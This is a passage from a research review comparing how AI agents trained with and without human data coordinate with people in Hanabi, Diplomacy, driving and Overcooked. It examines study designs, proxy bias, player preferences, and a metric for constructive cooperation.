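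The three-player results don't settle the question, because no trained OBL agent was available. Among the agents trained to play Hanabi within the data limit, self-play with a KL penalty scored highest, 2.5 points above FCP. BCP did little better than FCP, probably because its training partner, the clone fitted to the public three-player games, was a very poor player that averaged only 3.31 points with the proxies.

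In two-player Hanabi, training with fewer than 2,000 human games gave lower scores than OBL, a good method that uses no human data, but more data reversed the order. BCP trained with a clone of the full collection of about 100,000 games gained 3.2 points with two players and 6.9 with three, and its two-player score was 1.5 points above OBL's. That lead may overstate the benefit of human data, because the clone and the proxies learned from the same games.

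The challenge also tests how well agents predict the moves of recorded players. In the two-player game, the untrained clone had the lowest cross-entropy loss, 0.86, but averaged only 2.12 points with the proxies. BCP's loss was among the highest, at 10.82, yet it had the second-highest score under the data limit. An agent can therefore be a good partner for players like these even if it plays differently from them. All these scores come from games with models of people, and the ranking may be different with human partners.

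### Language models and written conventions

DeepSeek-R1 had no special training for Hanabi. A written description of the community's conventions raised its average two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91 but made almost no difference with three players. Its median two-player score was 0 with or without the description, so it lost all three lives in at least half its games. With the description, the remaining games must have averaged about 20 points or more. The model could play well much of the time, but a few errors reduced its score to zero. Its three-player score is slightly higher than that of self-play with a KL penalty, but 100 games are too few to separate two agents 0.6 points apart.

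Developers train language models on huge amounts of human text, which may include guides to Hanabi. A language model that coordinated well with people would show that an agent can learn to do so without games recorded for that purpose, but not that it can learn without human data.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Teams that mixed different models scored between what the weaker and stronger models scored with their own copies. This is encouraging because self-play agents from separate runs do far worse with each other than with their own copies. One possible explanation is that the language models learned similar habits from similar text.

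These scores aren't comparable with the challenge's, because teams kept their points after losing their third life and no human proxies took part. Each model played only ten games per team size, and the leading models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

A written instruction can also settle a convention in advance. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes a Hanabi agent trained with the instruction to play whichever cards its partner identifies by color. A language model turns the instruction into a preference for certain actions, which guides the agent's reinforcement learning much as a model cloned from human play would. In tests, people coordinated much better with the agent when they knew its instruction. Telling both sides the convention takes far less work than recording thousands of games. But the designer must be able to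 put the convention into words and partners must read it, so the method does not help with a stranger who already has other habits.

### Diplomacy and driving

Similar problems arise in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Players need one another's support to advance, even though they don't share a common payoff. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they have to judge one another's intentions from their moves.

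In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, which is zero-sum and so has none of the coordination problems. In the seven-player game, an agent built from human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, and a single DORA did badly against six agents built from human data. This is what one would expect if the game has several incompatible ways of cooperating.

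Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then trained agents to maximize

u(π) − λ·KL(π ‖ τ),

where u(π) is the expected reward and τ is a policy cloned from human games. The two policies appear in the opposite order from the Hanabi challenge's formula. This version mainly penalizes moves that people hardly ever make, while the Hanabi version mainly penalizes leaving out moves that people do make. The researchers also varied λ during training, so that the agent would prepare both for players who stick closely to human habits and for players who calculate more.

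Two versions of the agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people. Both versions had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. The tournament shows that human-regularized training works with real players, including experts. The evidence that training from scratch fails is less direct, because DORA's poor results came from games with models of people.

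In driving, a very small amount of human data may be enough. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) trained simulated drivers by self-play with a small penalty for departing from a human reference policy, using only 30 minutes of imperfect human demonstrations. The agents reached their goals 93% of the time, left the road 3.5% of the time and collided 3% of the time. They also drove more like the people in existing driving logs and did better on indirect measures of coordination with human drivers, especially where cars had to interact closely.

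Half an hour of demonstrations was probably enough because self-play taught the agents most of the driving, and the demonstrations only had to steer them toward a human style. Self-play on a much larger scale might produce safe drivers without any demonstrations, since agents are rewarded for reaching the goal without a crash whatever the local customs are. It would be less likely to teach them which driver usually gives way when two cars merge and either could go first.

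## What the human studies measure and why their rankings differ

Few studies have paired the same people with both agents trained with human data and agents trained without it. The table lists the main human studies in Overcooked. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) used the most recent kind of test, which measures how much people and agents rely on each other as well as how much they score.

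| Study | Year | People | Design | Games | Layouts | Both human-free and human-anchored agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 2019 | 60 | Each person met one of three agents | 400 steps (one minute) | Five standard | Yes |
| Strouse and colleagues | 2021 | 114 | Each person met four of five agents on each layout | 20 games of 300 steps (one minute) | Five standard | Yes |
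| Yu and colleagues | 2023 | 60 | Each person met all four agents on one layout | 24 scored games | Three standard-type, two new | No |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 2023 | 25 | Each person met all four agents | 40 seconds | Cramped Room, Coordination Ring | No |
| Liang and colleagues | 2024 | 80 | Nine agents in random order | One minute | Counter Circuit, Multi-strategy Counter | Yes |
| GOAT study | 2025 | 40 | Each person met all six agents | Six games | Counter Circuit, Multi-strategy Counter | Yes |
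| Jha and colleagues | 2025 | 80 | Each person met every agent on one layout | 200 steps | Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring | No |
| TALENTS study | 2025 | 119 | Each person met all three agents on one layout | Three games of four minutes | Three, with two recipes | No |
| CECP study | 2026 | 73 | Each person met all six agents on one layout | Six games of 200 steps | Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring | No |
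| State-blocking study | 2026 | 40 | Each person met all seven agents on every layout | 35 games of one minute | Five standard | No |
| Biswas and colleagues | 2026 | 36, including 5 in a pilot | Four agents tested | Fixed time limit | Counter Circuit, Forced Coordination | No |

Only four of the eleven studies can compare synthetic training partners with partners built from human data, and their results conflict. BCP, which uses human data, beat the human-free agents in 2019, lost to FCP in 2021 and beat FCP in 2024. GOAT, which is human-free, then beat both.

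### Why FCP beat BCP in 2021 and lost to it in 2024

In Liang and colleagues' study, people averaged 26.2 points with FCP and 53.5 with BCP on Counter Circuit, and 34.4 with FCP and 85.3 with BCP on Multi-strategy Counter. An earlier round of tests, which the researchers mark as outdated, produced the same ranking. But Strouse and colleagues found FCP at least as good as BCP on every layout, including Counter Circuit. The two studies differ in many ways that could explain the disagreement.

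| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human play per layout | 5 games of 1,200 steps, half of them used to train BCP's partner | Counter Circuit: 15 games of about 1,200 steps; Multi-strategy Counter: 38 games of about 400 steps |
| FCP's training partners | 96, from 32 seeds | 24, from 8 seeds |
| Agent's view | Color image of the 7 × 7 cells around it | Not stated; the network design suggests a grid encoding |
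| Learning algorithm | V-MPO | PPO |
| Length of training | 1 billion steps | 100 million steps with artificial partners, 150 million with human data |
| Kitchens per agent | All five | Apparently one |

Layout can't fully explain why the rankings differ, because both studies used Counter Circuit. It may partly explain the result on Multi-strategy Counter, where BCP also beat MEP.

BCP probably benefited from having more human data in Liang and colleagues' study. In 2021, BCP's partner learned from about 3,000 steps of human play per layout. Liang and colleagues had about 18,000 steps on Counter Circuit, though they held some back to fit a proxy, so their BCP agent's partner learned from perhaps three to six times as much human play. On Multi-strategy Counter, where their counts of the training games conflict, it learned from between one and a half and five times as much.

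But more human recordings can't make FCP worse, because it doesn't use them. On Counter Circuit in 2024, people scored almost three times as much with MEP, which also uses no human data, as with FCP. In Yu and colleagues' study, the two methods' scores on that layout had differed by less than one soup. Something other than human data must have held FCP back in 2024. MEP also beat BCP on Counter Circuit that year by more than one soup, so the reversal there seems to have more to do with a weak FCP agent than with a strong BCP agent.

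The number of seeds alone probably doesn't explain why FCP scored below BCP in 2024. When Strouse and colleagues increased the seeds from 8 to 32, FCP's average deliveries with their human proxy rose 16%, from 9.1 to 10.6. The same gain in 2024 would have raised FCP from 26 to about 31 points on Counter Circuit and from 34 to about 40 on Multi-strategy Counter, still far below BCP. Extra seeds might matter more with people or in a harder layout, since the 16% is an average over five layouts with one proxy.

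Another 2024 result suggests that the small population did matter. When GAMMA's generative model learned from FCP's population and produced new partners, the score on Counter Circuit rose from 26.2 to 57.9, slightly above BCP's. The population must have contained useful variety that an agent couldn't learn from by playing with its 24 members directly.

The published data can't separate the effects of the remaining differences. Strouse and colleagues argue that seeing the kitchen from the agent's own position helps it generalize. The view's fixed size also let them train one agent on all five kitchens, and the later work on generated kitchens suggests that such variety can itself improve coordination. But their BCP agent had the same advantages, so the view, the algorithm and the extra kitchens could explain the reversal only if they help FCP more than BCP. That is plausible, because an agent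 with 96 partners has more to learn than an agent with one and may benefit more from a better network or longer training. The 2021 agents trained for ten times as long as FCP did in 2024. In Liang and colleagues' study, the agents that used human data also trained 50% longer than the others, so the comparison of FCP with BCP there isn't quite even.

A factorial experiment, which varies several factors in every combination, could separate these explanations. Researchers would train FCP from 8 and from 32 seeds, and BCP on about 3,000 and about 15,000 steps of human play. They would build each of these four agents with both the 2021 and the 2024 software and give them all equal amounts of training. Each person would then play one game with each of the eight agents, on either Counter Circuit or Multi-strategy Counter. If the software changed the ranking, a follow-up could change the view, the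 algorithm and the number of kitchens one at a time.

The standard errors from 2024 are a poor guide to how many people this would take. FCP's average of 26.2 on Counter Circuit has a reported standard error of 0.96. If each soup earned 20 points, scores with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 9.3, so the standard error implies at least 93 games. But the study had only 80 people, and each apparently played with any given agent at most once. The analysis may have treated parts of a game as separate observations. FCP's deficit of 27 points is probably large enough to remain after a correction, but smaller differences in that study are less certain than the reported errors suggest.

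Suppose instead that scores with one agent vary by 20 points from game to game. If the software changes FCP's lead over BCP by one soup, the experiment would need about 32 people per layout to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a change of half a soup would take about 125. Playing time for the larger version would cost about $650 at the earlier rate of $19.46 an hour, and training the agents would be the main expense.

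### Why a human proxy favors BCP

Testing agents with a human proxy would be much cheaper than testing them with 250 people, but the comparison wouldn't be neutral. Although BCP's training partner and the proxy are fitted to different games, they share a network design, hand-made features and a training procedure, so they may also behave alike in ways that people don't.

One such habit comes from the 2019 rule that made a stuck clone move at random. An agent that learned to stay put until its partner moved out of the way could do the same with the proxy. A person might stand still for longer or get annoyed. Whether BCP learned this is unknown, and Strouse and colleagues found that their clones didn't need the rule. Carroll and colleagues thought their training clone was very likely closer to the proxy than to a real person.

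Liang and colleagues therefore chose not to use proxy scores to assess the methods trained on human data, because BCP can exploit the proxy in ways that don't carry over to people. Their results support this decision. On Counter Circuit, the agent trained with human-adaptive sampling learned faster than BCP, but its final score with the proxy was no higher. With people, it scored 91.1 points to BCP's 53.5. It had also outscored BCP in tests with unfamiliar self-play agents, so in this case those tests predicted the human result better than the human proxy did.

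A biased test can still be informative when the result goes against the bias. In 2021, FCP's lead over BCP with the proxy was convincing because the proxy was biased toward BCP, and FCP also led with people. In the same study, BCP did better than self-play with both the proxy and people, and so did FCP trained with unfinished partners compared with FCP trained without them. In 2024, adding GAMMA to FCP, CoMeDi and MEP improved results with both the proxy and people, although the gain for MEP on Counter Circuit wasn't significant with people.

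None of the 2019, 2021 and 2024 papers reports a correlation between proxy scores and human scores. Biswas and colleagues tested four agents trained without human data, pairing them with both proxies and people, so their results allow a small comparison. All four agents, including COLE, train with a population of artificial partners.

| Agent | Counter Circuit, proxy | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, proxy | Forced Coordination, people |
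|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

The four agents make six pairs. On Forced Coordination, the proxy ordered four pairs as people did, reversed one and tied one. On Counter Circuit, it ordered only two as people did, reversed three and tied one. HSP had the best proxy score on Counter Circuit but came third with people. (This is based on the paper's table; in its text, MEP is the highest scorer with the proxy.) The proxy did place FCP last or joint last on both layouts, as people did. Four agents are too few for a firm conclusion, but this disagreement can't come from the circularity that favors BCP, because none of the four had trained with a clone.

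Cross-play also has a mixed record. In Jha and colleagues' study, it ranked CEC above both FCP and E3T. People did score more with CEC than with FCP, but they scored more with E3T than with CEC. Both proxies and cross-play seem able to identify bad agents, but they are much less reliable for choosing among good ones, which is what researchers usually need to do when they compare new methods.

This also affects which agents people play with. Strouse and colleagues chose 32 seeds because scores with the proxy levelled off at that number, so nobody in their study played with an agent trained on a larger population.

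### How people change the score

A proxy behaves the same way whatever its partner does, but a person with a poor partner will try to work around it. Suppose someone can deliver two soups alone in a one-minute game. The pair would deliver three with a good agent, and one with a bad agent if the person kept trying to cooperate. But the person soon stops trying and cooks alone, so the pair with the bad agent delivers two. The measured difference between the agents is then one soup instead of two, even though the bad agent contributed nothing.

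A person can make up for a weak agent by doing all the work, and Liang and colleagues give this as a reason not to judge agents by score alone. It is possible only if the kitchen lets one person do everything and the agent keeps out of the way. In Forced Coordination, where both players are needed, a person can't hide an agent's failure to do its part.

In Counter Circuit, a person who knew the game might have scored higher with an idle partner standing in a corner than with many of the agents. When Carroll and colleagues filtered their recordings, they estimated that one person could earn roughly 180 points alone in 1,200 steps on this layout, or 60 points in 400 steps. In 2024, five of the nine agents, including BCP and FCP, averaged less than 60 with people. Some of the shortfall must be due to inexperience, since about half the participants were new to Overcooked.

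Liang and colleagues found that people's scores also rose as they played more games, regardless of the agent. Because the order of agents was random, this shouldn't favor any agent on average, but it adds noise, since an agent that played mostly in people's first games would look worse than an equally good one that played mostly in their last. In the 2019 study, everyone played the five layouts in the same order, so differences between layouts partly reflect practice. Strouse and colleagues gave people a solo practice game before they played with any agent, which should have removed some of the early learning.

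People get used to a particular partner as well as to the game. In 2019, people learned to work around rigid self-play agents within a single game. In most of these studies, a person spends only a minute or so with each agent on a layout, so the results measure how well strangers coordinate at first. Someone who uses the same kitchen robot every day would have time to learn its habits, and the advantage of a more flexible agent might shrink, or it might grow if the agent can learn too. A study in which people played ten games in a row with one agent would show which happens, and whether the ranking of FCP and BCP changes.

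### When people prefer a partner that doesn't score more

Scores also don't measure what the partnership is like for the person. In the 2021 study, people preferred BCP to population play, and the difference in score is unlikely to explain why. Assuming that both comparisons with FCP were equally precise, the reported statistics imply that the two differed by less than half a standard error in deliveries.

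Strouse and colleagues didn't test what caused the preference, but one participant's comment suggests that people value a partner that takes one role and leaves them the other.

Preferences and scores didn't match in 2024 either. Replacing BCP's clone with a generative model of the same human data lowered the average score on Multi-strategy Counter from 85.3 to 77.5, but people rated the generative agent's coordination more highly. The difference in score wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.075). CoMeDi also got high ratings on Counter Circuit, where it scored 19 points lower than MEP. In Jha and colleagues' study, people rated the CEC agents above E3T, which scored higher.

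A researcher who compares only scores could conclude that human recordings add nothing, even when they make an agent more pleasant to work with. Still, these results don't reverse the 2021 result, since people also preferred FCP to BCP, if only narrowly. Ratings have problems too, because a beginner may not know whether a collision was the agent's fault, and a partner that does all the work can seem helpful or rude. In 2024, one participant complained that BCP "did everything by himself" and overlooked the onions the participant had put on the counter.

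### High scores without cooperation

Biswas and colleagues wanted to measure cooperation without relying on the score or people's opinions. They describe the game in STRIPS, a notation from automated planning. For each action, they list the facts that must be true before a player can take it and the facts that it makes true or false. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players in which the facts that one action makes true are among those the other needs. If a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent later picks it up, the person's action has made the agent's possible.

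An interdependence counts as constructive if it meets two further conditions:

- The object must contribute to the goal, for instance by ending up in a soup.
- The object must not go round in a loop. The giver mustn't get it back in the same state, and the receiver mustn't have held it in that state before.

Two players who pass an onion back and forth therefore gain nothing on this measure.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31, of whom 23 didn't know Overcooked. The researchers counted how often people made an offer, which is an action the agent could follow up, such as putting an onion on the counter. They also counted how often the agent failed to follow up. The table gives averages for games with people. The per-soup figures are calculated from the average scores, at 20 points per soup.

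| Agent | Counter Circuit: constructive interdependencies per game | Per soup | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: constructive interdependencies per game | Per soup | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 1.89 | 0.5 | 70% | 11.37 | 4.0 | 38% |
| MEP | 0.92 | 0.4 | 82% | 8.69 | 3.9 | 40% |
| HSP | 1.38 | 0.7 | 81% | 12.05 | 4.0 | 41% |
| FCP | 0.97 | 0.9 | 98% | 7.06 | 4.0 | 37% |

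On Counter Circuit, a high score does not necessarily mean that the two players cooperated. Score and constructive interdependence were only weakly correlated (r = 0.19). COLE and its partners delivered almost four soups a game but exchanged something useful only about twice.

The correlation was strong on Forced Coordination (r = 0.81, p < .001), where the number of interdependencies mostly reflects the number of deliveries. Every soup needs three onions and a dish, and all four must cross the counter, so the table shows about four interdependencies per soup for every agent. Biswas and colleagues conclude that score is a reliable sign of cooperation where cooperation is required, but on this layout that is close to true by definition.

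The share of ignored offers probably exaggerates how uncooperative the agents were. A person may put an onion down by mistake or to free a hand. Even on Forced Coordination, where there is little other reason to put things on the counter, agents ignored about 40% of the offers. The rate on Counter Circuit was still 30 to 60 percentage points higher.

With a scripted partner, researchers don't have to guess what the partner intended. On Counter Circuit, the script kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook and serve. COLE failed to respond to 89% of these offers and MEP to 76%, while HSP and FCP responded to none and scored nothing in 50 games. HSP had passed more onions across this counter than its rivals in Yu and colleagues' study, so an agent that passes onions to its partner doesn't necessarily use the onions its partner passes back.

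However, a low count isn't always a fault, because two cooks who use separate pots and stay out of each other's way are coordinating well. Biswas and colleagues also didn't test BCP, so their counts don't show whether human data would help. The 2024 complaint about unnoticed onions suggests that training with a clone doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept help, though it is only one person's comment.

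The researchers also tried rewarding cooperation directly. They trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million steps on

r = r_task + 0.3·r_teaming,

where r_teaming counts constructive interdependencies. These rose steadily during training, while the reward for the task stayed about the same as without the bonus. The method needs no recordings, so it may be a cheap way to teach a human-free agent to accept what its partner offers. But Biswas and colleagues report only training curves for these agents, not games with people. An agent paid for handovers could also learn to pass onions across a counter when carrying them would be quicker, since the rule against loops doesn't forbid a needless pass in one direction.
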